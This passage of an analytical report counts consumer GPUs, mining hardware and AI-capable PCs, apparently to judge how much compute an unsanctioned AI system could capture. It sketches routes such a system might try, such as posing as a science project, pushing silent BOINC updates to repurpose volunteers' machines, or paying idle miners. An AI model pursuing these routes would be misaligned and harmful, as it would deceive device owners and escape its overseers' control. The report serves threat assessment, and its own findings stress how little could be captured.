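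The 2020 response also casts doubt on the claim that 5 to 10% of people who hear about volunteer computing join. About 700,000 people signed up, which at that rate would mean only 7 to 14 million had heard of the project. That seems low for a project in the news worldwide during a lockdown.

An unsanctioned system would struggle to do even this well by asking people to donate computing power. It would have to advertise, and its volunteers' computers would have to keep contacting a server that the authorities could find and shut down. It might pose as a science project. BOINC lets projects update the software on volunteers' machines without asking them again, so owners might not notice a change of purpose. But the people who joined Folding@home were responding to a real pandemic and a project with a twenty-year record, and even so, most of them soon left.

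## Paid machines: Ethereum mining before 2022 as a count of graphics cards

Unlike Folding@home, Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network that started in 2015, paid the people who ran its computers. They earned $18 billion in 2021, according to K33's *Ethereum miners are not looking forward to the merge* (2022). At its peak in May 2022, the network probably had 20 to 27 million graphics cards working on one task, 70 to 100 times as many as Folding@home had two years earlier. Nobody kept a register of the cards, so this estimate is based on the network's total guessing speed.

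### How mining on graphics cards worked

Ethereum added a new block of transactions about every 13 seconds. To add one, a miner had to guess a number that solved a puzzle, and the first to succeed received new coins and fees. Someone with a few cards would rarely win alone, so most miners joined a pool, which divided the guessing among its members and split the income.

Bitcoin miners had long since moved from graphics cards to purpose-built machines that guess much faster and can do nothing else. Ethereum's designers wanted to keep ordinary computers competitive. *EIP-1057*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, explains that they made each guess need a lot of memory and bandwidth, which a special chip cannot supply much more cheaply than a graphics card can. Under the Ethereum Foundation's specification of the algorithm, Ethash, each guess took 64 reads of 128 bytes from a large table of data,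 or 8,192 bytes.

Dividing a card's memory bandwidth by 8,192 bytes gives the most guesses it could make per second. An RTX 4060, with 272 GB/s, could have made about 33 million guesses per second (33 MH/s), and an RTX 4090, with 1,008 GB/s, about 123 MH/s. In *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*, the graphics-card analyst Jon Peddie gives 120 to 130 MH/s for the RTX 3090, whose memory is nearly as fast as the RTX 4090's. Miners often ran memory above its rated speed, which explains the upper end.

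The table also had to fit in the card's memory. It started at 1 gibibyte and grew by about 8 mebibytes every 30,000 blocks, so by the last mined block, number 15,537,393, it had passed 5 gibibytes. Cards with 4 gigabytes could no longer mine by then. Nearly every card still mining could have held a model with 8 billion parameters stored at 4 bits per parameter.

### Reading the hash rate

The network adjusted the puzzle's difficulty, the average number of guesses needed to find a block, to keep blocks arriving at a steady rate. If a block takes 13 quadrillion guesses on average and one arrives every 13 seconds, miners must be making a quadrillion guesses per second, or 1,000 TH/s.

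Etherscan's *Ethereum Network Hash Rate Chart* shows a daily peak of 1,127 TH/s on 13 May 2022, while CoinShares' *Beyond Bitcoin* (2025) gives about 1,240 TH/s in mid-June. The artist and programmer Kyle McDonald found in *Ethereum Emissions* (2021) that estimates from different websites can differ by 5 to 8%, so some of this gap is normal. The lower figure is safer because ether's price was falling that spring and miners were already leaving.

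Ethereum's hash rate fell to a low of about 465 TH/s in July 2021, weeks after China banned mining, and had risen to 747 TH/s by November, according to The Block's *Ethereum hash rate sets all-time high as price surges* (2021).

### From guesses to cards

Some of the 1,127 TH/s came from purpose-built machines, which existed for Ethereum despite its designers' efforts to prevent them. Nobody seems to have published their share, but it can be roughly estimated from where they went when Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022. According to the mining pool f2pool's *PoW Round Up* (2022), most moved to Ethereum Classic, an older branch of Ethereum, whose hash rate rose from 80 to 240 TH/s in 24 hours. That increase was 18% of the hash rate Ethereum had just lost. Graphics cards moved there too, so the purpose-built share was probably below 18%. It was probably lower still in May, because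 the chip maker Bitmain didn't launch its new Ethereum machine until July. Assuming a 10% share leaves 1,014 TH/s for graphics cards.

The speed of a typical card is harder to estimate. McDonald collected thousands of benchmarks submitted by miners and found that the median card drew 109 watts. He also estimated speed per watt in three ways. The trend in the benchmarks reached 0.48 MH/s per watt by September 2022. Some members of the mining pool Nanopool had named their machines after their hardware ("moneta_3060Ti_1", for example), and these machines averaged 0.38. Statistics from HiveOS, a program for monitoring mining machines, gave 0.34. Multiplying each figure by 109 watts gives 52, 41 and 37 MH/s per card, which implies about 19.5, 25 and 27 million cards. The lower counts are more plausible because the last two samples date from autumn 2021 and miners kept buying newer cards after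 that.

The purpose-built share matters less. Lowering it from 10% to 5% raises each count by about 6%, and raising it to 20% lowers each by 11%. Across all these assumptions, the counts range from 17 to 29 million cards.

The mix of cards matters even more for AI, as two models that HiveOS listed in large numbers show. Nvidia's RTX 3070, from 2020, made about 60 MH/s and has tensor cores. Scaling by cores and clock speed, as for the RTX 4060, gives it 163 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.082 H100e. AMD's RX 580, from 2017, made about 30 MH/s but has no tensor cores. Its ordinary cores reach 6.2 teraFLOP/s, or 0.003 H100e. Matching one RTX 3070 took about two RX 580s for mining, but by this measure it takes 26 for AI work.

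The table assumes that miners used only these two cards, in different proportions, to reach 1,014 TH/s.

| Share of cards that are RTX 3070s | Average per card, MH/s | Cards, millions | Nominal compute, million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 34 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 36 | 28 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 42 | 24 | 0.8 |
| 55% | 47 | 22 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 60 | 17 | 1.4 |

From the first row to the last, the number of cards halves while the AI compute grows thirteenfold, so a pool with more mining cards can have less AI compute.

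Nvidia made 55% of the cards on HiveOS in November 2021, which is roughly the upper limit on the share with tensor cores in that sample. AMD's gaming cards of the time had none, and neither did older Nvidia models such as the GTX 1080, which also appear in McDonald's data. A reasonable guess for the share at the peak is 40%, which gives about 24 million cards with tensor cores, or 0.8 million H100e, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 1.0 million H100e. The true figure could be higher because Nvidia limited the mining speed of many RTX 30 cards to discourage miners, so a given hash rate may have come from more of these cards than the table assumes.

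By this estimate, the whole network had about as much nominal compute as CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025, or 1.6% of the 50 million H100e of AI chips sold by late 2026.

H100e understates the mining cards' capacity to generate text for a single user. A card doing this reads all of the model's parameters for each new word or part of a word, so memory bandwidth usually limits its speed. Ethereum's hash rate measured that bandwidth, whatever the mix of cards. Each guess read 8,192 bytes, so at 1,014 TH/s the cards read 8.3 million terabytes per second, as much as 2.5 million H100s can at their rated speed. Each card had 6 to 24 gigabytes of memory, though, so the cards could have served only small models this way.

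### Checking the count against power and purchases

McDonald estimated the network's power draw on the peak day at 3.3 gigawatts (range 2.3 to 4.6), or about 2.8 gigawatts without cooling and grid losses. *How Much ETH Hashrate Can Ethereum Classic and Other Coins Absorb?* (Harper and Vera, 2022) used data on the hardware of customers of Luxor, a mining company, to estimate average consumption at 2.55 joules per million guesses, which is 2.9 gigawatts at the peak hash rate. Both estimates start from the same hash rate, so their close agreement supports only the figure for hardware efficiency. At about 125 watts per card, including the power supply and the rest of the machine, 2.9 gigawatts would run 23 million cards, or 21 million after subtracting purpose-built machines.

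Sales figures are a more independent check. The used-card retailer Bitpro estimated that Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on graphics cards between late 2020 and early 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* divides this by an average price of $1,056 to get 14.2 million cards. That would be 19% of the about 73.5 million desktop cards shipped in that time. If miners bought high-end cards at their average early 2021 price of $1,358, the total would be 11 million.

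If those 14.2 million new cards averaged 60 MH/s, they supplied 852 TH/s of the peak. About 5 million RX 580s would supply the rest, for a total of just under 20 million cards.

Peddie's estimate was much lower, at 700,000 cards for the first quarter of 2021. Peddie compares the number of graphics cards sold with the number of PCs sold and attributes any rise above the usual ratio to miners, because miners don't need a new PC for each card. The method misses people who mined on a gaming computer they had bought anyway, and Peddie warns that shortages and resellers had made it less precise. Six quarters at that rate would give only 4.2 million cards. Yet the network added 484 TH/s between 20 May 2021 and the peak a year later, the output of about 8 million RTX 3070s. Either miners bought far more cards later in the boom or many existing cards joined in. Bitpro's estimate fits the hash rate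 better.

### Who owned the cards

Ordinary gaming computers with one card produced very little of the hash rate. McDonald looked at about 69,000 active machines a day on Nanopool. Those under 100 MH/s, which would usually have one card, were 31% of the machines but produced only 3% of the hash rate. Those over 350 MH/s, typically with about six cards, produced 74%.

If the other pools were similar, 3% of the peak would be 0.5 to 1 million single cards. That is two to four times what Folding@home's volunteers lent, so money attracted more casual owners than goodwill did. But the difference between the two totals comes mostly from machines that people built for mining. Payment at this level led to new hardware being built, which a capture share does not count.

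No single person controlled these machines, but pools came closest. According to McDonald, f2pool's share of Ethereum's hash rate jumped from about 8% to nearly 25% after China tightened its rules in September 2021. At that November's hash rate, a quarter of the network was about 4 million cards. But a pool could only hand out guessing jobs, and its members could leave within minutes. Merritt, Waters and colleagues (2022) reported in *State of the Network* that the Bitcoin pool Poolin lost nearly half its share of the network within days of freezing withdrawals in September 2022.

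### What happened when the payments stopped

In the Merge, on 15 September 2022, Ethereum replaced miners with owners who lock up coins as a deposit. Mining income fell from more than $20 million a day to zero. The network's hash rate had already dropped with ether's price to about 874 TH/s, equivalent to around 19 million cards.

Harper and Vera had calculated a week earlier that other coins could absorb only 139 TH/s, or 16% of Ethereum's hash rate, before an average miner paying 6 cents per kilowatt-hour stopped making money. Miners switched to them anyway, and Ethereum Classic's hash rate peaked near 307 TH/s on the day of the Merge, then fell by almost half in under two weeks (Samuel Haig, *More Than 80% of Ethereum Miners Pull the Plug After Merge*). Ergo's hash rate fell from 234 to 26 TH/s, but these figures aren't directly comparable with Ethereum's because Ergo's algorithm lets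 a card guess faster.

A month after the Merge, 23% of Ethereum's former hash rate was still being used to mine other coins, according to a tracker quoted in *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (DSHR's Blog, 2022). Miners were switching off the equivalent of 33,000 RTX 3070s a day. If graphics cards and purpose-built machines had stopped mining at the same rate, about 4 million cards were still running and 14 million had stopped. The true number still running was probably lower, since purpose-built machines were the most likely to stay profitable.

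The price of electricity explains the speed of the collapse. Before the Merge, 874 TH/s took about 2.2 gigawatts, or 53 gigawatt-hours a day, so miners' income of $20 million a day came to 37 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity took just over a quarter of that at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average price that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance assumes in its model. Ethereum Classic miners earned $5.7 million in the first ten days after the Merge, according to Merritt and colleagues. At 200 TH/s, that is under 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than most households pay for electricity.

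Owners switched their cards off when mining no longer covered the cost of electricity, while during the boom the price and supply of cards limited growth. The Cambridge researchers and McDonald both expect older cards to come back on when a coin's price rises. The number of cards in use rose and fell with what mining paid, and it fell much faster than it had risen.

It is less clear where the 14 million cards went. Harper (2022) reported in *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?* that used prices for the RTX 3070, 3080 and 3090 had already fallen by about 60% in the year to August 2022, and expected them to fall another 15 to 50% by the end of the year. That points to heavy selling, and many of the cards probably ended up in gaming computers. Others stayed in storage. One miner told The Block, in *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* (2022),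 that he would pause his machines rather than sell them. Nobody has counted how many owners did the same.

Some mining sites reused their power and space for Bitcoin machines. DSHR's Blog attributes a 20% rise in Bitcoin's hash rate to this and concludes that the Merge saved only about 35% of Ethereum's electricity. That savings estimate seems too low. Vera, of Luxor, estimated that only about 4% of Bitcoin's hash rate had come from former Ethereum sites in the two weeks before, and another analyst pointed out that cooler weather had let large miners run with fewer interruptions.

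### The few that turned to AI

CoreWeave is the best-known miner to have moved into AI. Its three founders were commodities traders whose mining hobby grew into a company that mined ether on Nvidia cards, according to *Here’s what CoreWeave’s new $19 billion valuation really means* (Goldman, 2024). It sold computing for AI before the Merge and concentrated on it afterwards. By the end of 2024 it had more than 250,000 graphics processors in 32 data centres, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused cloud computing provider CoreWeave files for an estimated $3.5 billion IPO* (2025). But it grew by buying data-centre chips, and carried over its experience of running graphics processors at scale much more than its old cards.

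Companies that tried to reuse mining cards did so on a small scale. Hut 8 bought $30 million of cards in 2021, which McDonald estimates was 20,000 to 60,000 cards. Before the Merge, it planned to move 180 of them to AI and visual effects, according to Blockworks' *Miners Hive Blockchain Technologies, Hut 8 Prep for Ethereum Merge*. Hive, a Canadian miner with 38,000 Nvidia cards, reported that its AI business earned a little over $1 million a year, according to Blockworks' coverage of the company dropping "Blockchain" from its name.

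The way miners built their machines accounts for some of this. Each card guesses alone, so miners connected six or more of them to a cheap processor over slow links. Such a machine would be bad at running a model split across several cards. McDonald notes that everything in a dedicated machine apart from the cards could draw as little as 20 watts. The cards also used a lot of power for their nominal AI compute. The peak figures of 3.3 gigawatts and 0.8 million H100e work out to about 4 kilowatts per H100e, compared with 1.5 kilowatts for the data-centre chips that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025.

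Idle cards were nonetheless cheap to hire in principle. In October 2022, running the 14 million idle cards would have used about 42 gigawatt-hours a day, which costs $4.2 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An offer slightly above that might have brought many of them back, for a nominal 0.5 million H100e. Ethereum miners had switched their cards to a different coin within a day when it paid better, and most had no reason to care who was buying the work.

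An unsanctioned system would still need at least $1.5 billion a year for electricity alone. Ethereum paid its miners by issuing coins that people wanted to buy. The system would also need the cards' owners to run its software, whereas miners ran programs they knew and could check against their earnings. Like an appeal for volunteers, the offer would have to be public. AI companies could have made the same offer openly when demand for chips surged in 2023, but they mostly queued for Nvidia's data-centre chips instead.

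## Consumer graphics cards today

Roughly 190 million graphics cards are in use in desktop computers, at least seven times as many as were mining Ethereum at its peak. Together with the graphics chips in gaming laptops, they have a nominal compute of about 14 million H100e, more than a quarter of the 50 million H100e of AI chips sold by late 2026. Nobody counts the cards in people's homes, so the estimates of 190 million cards and 14 million H100e are based on sales figures, an assumed service life and a survey of gamers.

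### How many cards are in use

Jon Peddie Research tracks shipments of add-in boards, the graphics cards that plug into a desktop computer. Peddie's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026) reports 44.8 million for the whole of 2025 and 11.2 million for the third quarter of 2026. Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (2026) reports 12.5 million for the second quarter, which implies about 11.4 million for the first. The total is about 80 million cards in seven quarters. The quarterly figures are slightly uncertain. Peddie's *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter* (2026), released a week before the third-quarter add-in board report, gave a fall of 4% for the same cards, which would mean 12 million instead of 11.2 million.

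How many older cards to add depends on how long cards last. Epoch AI thinks a typical Nvidia data-centre chip lasts three to six years. If graphics cards last five, every card sold since late 2021 is still in use. About 12 million cards shipped in each of the first two quarters of that period, during the mining boom. Sales then slumped and did not reach 12.5 million a quarter until spring 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back* (2026). Assuming 8 million a quarter for the 11 quarters from spring 2022 to the end of 2024 gives 88 million cards. Adding the 24 million from the first two quarters and the 80 million sold since 2024 brings the total to 192 million. Each extra million per quarter in the slump would add 11 million. A four-year life gives about 150 million cards and a six-year life about 240 million.

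Peddie's firm also forecasts an installed base of 193 million desktop cards at the end of 2030. This nearly matches the five-year estimate, but that estimate is for today. The forecast does support the assumed service life. If shipments fell by 2.5% a year from 2025, as the firm expected at the time, about 208 million cards would ship from 2026 to 2030. For 193 million to be in use at the end of that period, a card would have to last a little under five years.

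### Which cards people own

The best evidence on which graphics card models people own comes from Steam, the game shop run by the American company Valve. tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) describes a monthly opt-in survey with results given only as percentages. Gamers own better graphics cards than other people, so the survey overstates the power of the average card. It also misses office computers and most of the workstations that engineers and designers use.

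The mix of respondents also changes from month to month. In September 2026, the share using Steam in Simplified Chinese rose 7.4 points to 31%, and the RTX 5070, a gaming card from 2025, went from 3.6% to 5.9% of computers, according to Valve's full results (2026). A month later the card's share was back at about 3.6%, and the older RTX 3060 led. Lilly (2026), in *GeForce RTX 3060 Surges Past RTX 5070 In Wild Steam Survey Reversal*, attributed the change to which regions took part. The November survey had a steadier mix of languages, and TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) lists the RTX 5070 at 3.68% and the RTX 3060 at 3.57%.

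These swings affect the total less than they might seem to. The average desktop RTX card, weighted by each model's share, comes to about 0.11 H100e in September 2026, compared with 0.10 using the November 2025 results from Valve (2025).

Nvidia advertises the speed of its newest cards at 4 bits, so their figures need adjusting before conversion to H100e. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *NVIDIA Blackwell GeForce RTX 50 Series Opens New World* gives 3,352 trillion "AI operations" per second for the RTX 5090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card. Blackwell chips like this one do twice as many operations at 4 bits as at 8, according to HWCooling's *Blackwell*, and the advertised figure also assumes sparsity, which doubles it again. The 8-bit speed without sparsity is therefore a quarter of the advertised figure, or 838 trillion, which equals 0.42 H100e. Dividing the advertised figure by the H100's 1,979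 trillion would overstate the result as 1.7.

Laptop chips are weaker than desktop cards of the same name. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List* rates the laptop RTX 5090 at 1.4 to 1.8 quadrillion operations per second, depending on its power limit. The same division gives 0.18 to 0.23 H100e, about half the desktop card's figure.

In September, 13% of the surveyed computers had a graphics chip labelled as a laptop model, and about 67% had a desktop card. At roughly one laptop for every five desktop cards, there would be 38 million laptops alongside 190 million desktop cards. The laptop figure could be too low, since many people with a powerful work laptop don't use Steam.

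Peddie's firm expects 3 billion graphics processors in use by 2029, including those built into the main processor, with discrete graphics (a separate chip) in 12% of PCs (Peddie, 2026, *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter*). At the firm's 1.23 graphics processors per PC, that would be about 2.4 billion PCs, 290 million of them with discrete graphics. Subtracting the forecast 193 million desktop cards leaves a rough upper figure of 100 million laptops with discrete graphics. The two forecasts end in different years and neither describes today, so this number belongs only in a high case.

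### The sum

The table groups desktop cards into four classes. The H100e for each class is the average of its models, weighted by their September shares. Each model's speed is scaled from its core count and clock speed. The high-end class covers the RTX 5070 Ti through the RTX 5090 and similar RTX 40 cards. The upper midrange is mostly the RTX 5070, the RTX 4070 family and the RTX 3080, and the mainstream class holds the other RTX cards. The last class combines AMD cards, older Nvidia cards without tensor cores and basic office cards. Its 0.02 H100e is an assumption, too low for AMD's newest models and too high for most of the others.

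On Steam, these classes make up about 10%, 19%, 44% and 27% of desktop cards. The high case applies those shares to all 240 million cards. To correct for Steam's bias toward gamers, the middle case applies them to two-thirds of 190 million cards, and the low case to half of 150 million. Both put the remaining cards in the weakest class.

| Class | Low, million cards × H100e = million H100e | Middle | High |
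|---|---|---|---|
| High-end | 8 × 0.23 = 1.8 | 13 × 0.23 = 3.0 | 24 × 0.23 = 5.5 |
| Upper midrange | 14 × 0.13 = 1.8 | 24 × 0.13 = 3.1 | 46 × 0.13 = 6.0 |
| Mainstream | 33 × 0.07 = 2.3 | 56 × 0.07 = 3.9 | 105 × 0.07 = 7.4 |
| AMD, older and office cards | 95 × 0.02 = 1.9 | 97 × 0.02 = 1.9 | 65 × 0.02 = 1.3 |
| Laptops | 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 | 38 × 0.05 = 1.9 | 100 × 0.05 = 5.0 |
| **Total** | **about 9** | **about 14** | **about 25** |

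A cruder estimate gives a similar total. If 150 million cards average 0.05 H100e, slightly less than an RTX 4060, they add up to 7.5 million H100e. The high case is less likely than the low one because it treats every card as if a Steam user owned it.

The share of workstation cards is hard to estimate. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 uses the same chip as the RTX 5090, with more of its units switched on and 96 gigabytes of memory, according to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*. Each card would count as about 0.46 H100e. Even a million of them would add only about 460,000 H100e, so leaving them out doesn't change the total much.

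The rule for what counts as an AI chip changes the total far more. Under the threshold in AI 2027's forecast, the only gaming cards in Valve's table that qualify are the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090. Together they were in 1% of the surveyed computers. In the middle case that is about 2 million cards and 0.7 million H100e, a twentieth of the total.

### A falling share

The middle case for consumer graphics cards equals 28% of the 50 million H100e of AI chips sold by late 2026. That share was much higher a short time ago.

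The total computing power of consumer cards in use grows by close to a fifth each year, while that of data centres has been growing about threefold a year. About 45 million new desktop cards a year, at 0.1 H100e each, add 4.5 million H100e, and some 38 million old cards leaving use, at 0.05 H100e each, remove 1.9 million. The table extends the consumer growth rate backward and forward from late 2026. For data centres, it uses the estimates given earlier up to late 2026 and extends the growth rate from there.

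| End of year | AI chips sold, million H100e | Consumer cards, million H100e | Consumer cards ÷ AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7 | 10 | 140% |
| 2025 | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 2026 | 50 | 14 | 28% |
| 2027 | 150 | 17 | 11% |
| 2028 | 450 | 20 | 4% |

At the end of 2024, the world's gaming cards probably still had more nominal compute than all the AI chips ever sold. If data centres grow only 2.5-fold a year, their share in 2028 would be 6% instead of 4%.

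Peddie estimates that 3.75 million data-centre graphics processors shipped in the third quarter of 2026, 29% more than in the second. If they averaged 2.5 H100e each, like Nvidia's B300, they added about 9 million H100e. The 11.2 million desktop cards shipped that quarter added about 1.1 million.

### How much memory they hold

Memory decides which models a card can run, but the survey's memory figures are less reliable. In September, 27% of computers reported 16 gigabytes of video memory. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) gives 17% for November, with 35% at 8 gigabytes, 21% at 12 and 2.3% at 24. That drop is too large to come from people replacing their cards in two months. TechPowerUp suspects a reporting bug, which Valve hasn't confirmed, and notes that the list of card models shows no such shift. HotHardware had guessed that the 16-gigabyte figure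 included computers whose graphics share the main memory, and some whose main memory Steam misread as video memory.

The list of models allows a check. Cards that always have at least 16 gigabytes made up 10% of computers in September. If every card that comes in two versions, such as the RTX 5060 Ti, were the larger one, the share would be 17%. The survey's own memory table put it at 37%. It is safer to assign memory by class of card:

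| Class | Gigabytes per card | Low, petabytes | Middle, petabytes | High, petabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end | 18 | 144 | 234 | 432 |
| Upper midrange | 12 | 168 | 288 | 552 |
| Mainstream | 9 | 297 | 504 | 945 |
| AMD, older and office cards | 5 | 475 | 485 | 325 |
| Laptops | 7 | 210 | 266 | 700 |
| **Total** | | **1,294** | **1,777** | **2,954** |

A petabyte is a million gigabytes. The middle total averages 7.8 gigabytes per card, close to the 8.4 gigabytes per computer in Valve's November 2025 results, when fewer computers reported 16 gigabytes.

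If data-centre chips have 80 gigabytes of memory per H100e, as the H100 does, 50 million H100e have 4,000 petabytes. Consumer cards have 28% as much compute as the data centres and, on this assumption, 44% as much memory. The true memory figure is lower, because newer data-centre chips have more memory relative to their compute. A B300, for example, has 288 gigabytes for 2.5 H100e, or about 115 per H100e.

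The models this memory can run depend on how it is divided among cards. At 4 bits per parameter, with a quarter of the memory kept free as working space, an 8-gigabyte card holds a model of about 12 billion parameters and a 16-gigabyte card holds one of about 24 billion. In the middle case, about 19 to 33 million desktop cards have 16 gigabytes or more. Most of the remaining memory is on cards with 12 gigabytes or less, in separate homes.

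### The shortage of 2026

AI data centres have taken a growing share of the world's memory production, and makers of gaming cards have to compete for the rest. In October 2026 the RTX 5070 was selling far above its $550 list price (Murtaza, 2026, *The RTX 5070 is now the most popular GPU on Steam*). Sales didn't fall at once. According to Peddie, buyers rushed to get cards before prices rose further, which made the second quarter the best in four years and left fewer customers for the third.

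Desktop card shipments normally rise by 13.6% in the third quarter, according to Peddie (2026), in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*. This year they fell by 9.9%. With the usual rise, 14.2 million cards would have shipped instead of 11.2 million. The missing 3 million would have added about 0.3 million H100e, or 2% of the middle case, so one weak quarter has little effect on the total stock. Shipments of all discrete graphics chips for PCs fell 11% from a year earlier, while desktop cards fell 6.6%, so shipments of laptop chips fell more sharply.

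A long shortage would matter more. In November, Peddie's firm forecast that shipments would fall by 9.1% a year, to 33.6 million cards in 2028, compared with the 2.5% yearly drop it had expected a few months earlier. Most of the fall must come after 2026, because 35 million cards had already shipped by September. If shipments stayed at the 2028 level until 2030, the five-year total would be roughly 180 million cards, slightly fewer than today's.

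People also keep old cards longer when new ones cost too much, so the number of cards in use stays high while their average age rises. Tbreak reports that Nvidia put the 12-gigabyte RTX 3060, a 2021 design, back on sale in 2026. Peddie expects that card makers may stop adding memory to each new generation, or charge more for it. The growth of a fifth a year in the table above is therefore probably too high for the next two years. Meanwhile, the memory chips that gamers can't afford are going into the data centres on the other side of the comparison.

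### How much of it anyone has captured

A pool of 14 million H100e is eight times what OpenAI had in December 2025. How much of it an unsanctioned system could use depends almost entirely on the share it could capture. Folding@home's 280,000 graphics cards would be 0.15% of today's 190 million.

Ethereum did far better. At its peak, its miners ran the equivalent of a tenth or more of today's desktop cards. A tenth of the middle estimate for today's pool would be 1.4 million H100e, more than Anthropic had at the end of 2025. But the miners earned billions of dollars a year, and nobody has controlled more than a small part of the world's graphics cards. Using even 1% of the pool, or 140,000 H100e, would require control of more than 2 million computers and would provide less than 0.3% of the computing power of the AI chips sold.

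## AI-capable laptops, desktops and phones

Roughly 240 million PCs and a billion phones have a neural processor built into their main chip, so they can run AI models without a graphics card. Their combined nominal compute is about 25 million H100e, compared with 14 million for consumer graphics cards and 50 million for AI chips sold by late 2026. An unsanctioned system could use very little of this compute, because most of these devices have small memories or run on batteries. The exception is perhaps 3 million machines with at least 64 gigabytes of unified memory, which can hold models too large for any gaming card.

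### What a neural processor's rating counts

A neural processor, like a graphics card's tensor cores, multiplies thousands of pairs of low-precision numbers at a time and adds up the results. It needs only a few watts, so it suits jobs such as transcribing speech or blurring the background of a video call. Counterpoint Research sorts AI laptops into classes by performance, and those in its basic class can do only entry-level generative tasks.

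Makers rate these units in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. The figure is a peak, usually for 8-bit numbers, and it counts a multiplication and the addition that follows as two operations. Microsoft requires 40 TOPS, or 0.02 H100e, for laptops sold under its Copilot+ label.

For generating text, this rating hardly matters, because memory bandwidth is usually the limit, as it would be for the mining cards. A dense model uses all its parameters to write each token (a word or part of a word). With 8 billion parameters that takes 16 billion operations, so a 40 TOPS unit could in theory write 2,500 tokens per second. But the chip's own cache is far too small for the model, so at 4 bits per parameter it has to fetch 4 gigabytes from the computer's memory for every token. An ordinary laptop's memory delivers about 120 gigabytes per second, enough for 30 tokens. The general rule is:

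**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

The rating matters more while the model reads its prompt, because the chip can work on many tokens each time it fetches the parameters. Clark's *Import AI 432* describes how Exo Labs, which makes software for running AI at home, used this difference to split one job between two machines. An Nvidia DGX Spark, which has four times the compute, read the prompt, and a Mac Studio, which has three times the memory bandwidth, wrote the answer. The pair finished 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone and 1.9 times as fast as the DGX Spark alone.

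### One pool of memory

The graphics unit in a machine with unified memory can use nearly all of the machine's memory, while a gaming PC's graphics card can reach the computer's main memory only over a slow link. Makers usually build unified memory from the cheaper kind found in laptops, so it is larger and slower than a gaming card's memory.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* shows that the DGX Spark has more memory than a desktop RTX 5070 gaming card, but that the memory is slower. The graphics unit in the DGX Spark's GB10 chip has 6,144 cores, the same number as the RTX 5070. The DGX Spark has 128 gigabytes of memory at 273 GB/s, while the RTX 5070 has 12 gigabytes at 672 GB/s.

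A large memory is most useful for mixture-of-experts models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b needs about 60 gigabytes of memory but uses only about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters, or 2.7 gigabytes, at a time. The table applies the rule to this model and to dense models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, all stored at about 4 bits per parameter. *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Apple Silicon* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives the bandwidth of the M5 Max, Apple's high-end laptop and desktop chip.

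| Machine | Memory, GB | Bandwidth, GB/s | 8 billion, dense | 70 billion, dense | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop | 16 | 120 | 30 | does not fit | does not fit |
| Gaming PC's RTX 4090 | 24 | 1,008 | 252 | does not fit | does not fit |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 128 | 256 | 64 | 7 | 95 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 | 273 | 68 | 8 | 101 |
| Mac with M5 Max | 128 | 614 | 154 | 18 | 227 |

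The last three columns give the maximum tokens per second that the memory allows. The gaming card is by far the fastest with a small model. Larger models can be stored partly in a gaming PC's main memory, but that part then runs more slowly because main memory is slower.

Apple (2026) sells a Mac Studio with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of about 770 billion parameters at 4 bits with a quarter of the memory kept free. Owners can also link machines to pool their memory. NVIDIA ran a model with 235 billion parameters on two DGX Sparks at 11.7 tokens per second, and the blogger Jeff Geerling pooled 1.5 terabytes across several Macs (*1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*).

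### How fast current machines are

Measured speeds fall short of the limit by varying amounts. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) compares StorageReview's tests of a dense model with 27 billion parameters, which takes up about 16 gigabytes in the format used. The Llama figures come from the Exo Labs experiment, in which the Mac wrote 32 tokens in 0.85 seconds. Raschka measured the speeds for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller counterpart of gpt-oss-120b, in *DGX Spark and Mac Mini for Local PyTorch Development*.

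| Machine | Model | Read per token, GB | Limit, tokens/s | Measured, tokens/s | Measured ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell desktop with Nvidia GB10 | Qwen3.8 27B | 16 | 17 | 11.0 | 64% |
| ASUS desktop with Nvidia RTX Spark | Qwen3.8 27B | 16 | 17 | 13.1 | 77% |
| Corsair desktop with Intel workstation card | Qwen3.8 27B | 16 | 38 | 19.8 | 52% |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | Llama 3.1 8B, 16-bit | 16 | 51 | 38 | 74% |
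| DGX Spark | gpt-oss-20b | 1.9 | 144 | 45 | 31% |
| Mac mini, M4 Pro | gpt-oss-20b | 1.9 | 144 | 45 | 31% |

The limit for the RTX Spark assumes the GB10's bandwidth, because Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* describes the platform as a GB10 chip paired with Windows. Voltgrid News warns that StorageReview's tests used different operating systems and software, and that the reviews do not always state the text length. The gap between the Dell and the ASUS may therefore have little to do with the hardware.

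The last two rows give the clearest support for the rule. The DGX Spark has far more computing power than the Mac mini but the same bandwidth, 273 GB/s, and the two generated text at the same speed. Both were well below the limit, probably because a mixture-of-experts model reads so little data per token that other delays take up a larger share of the time.

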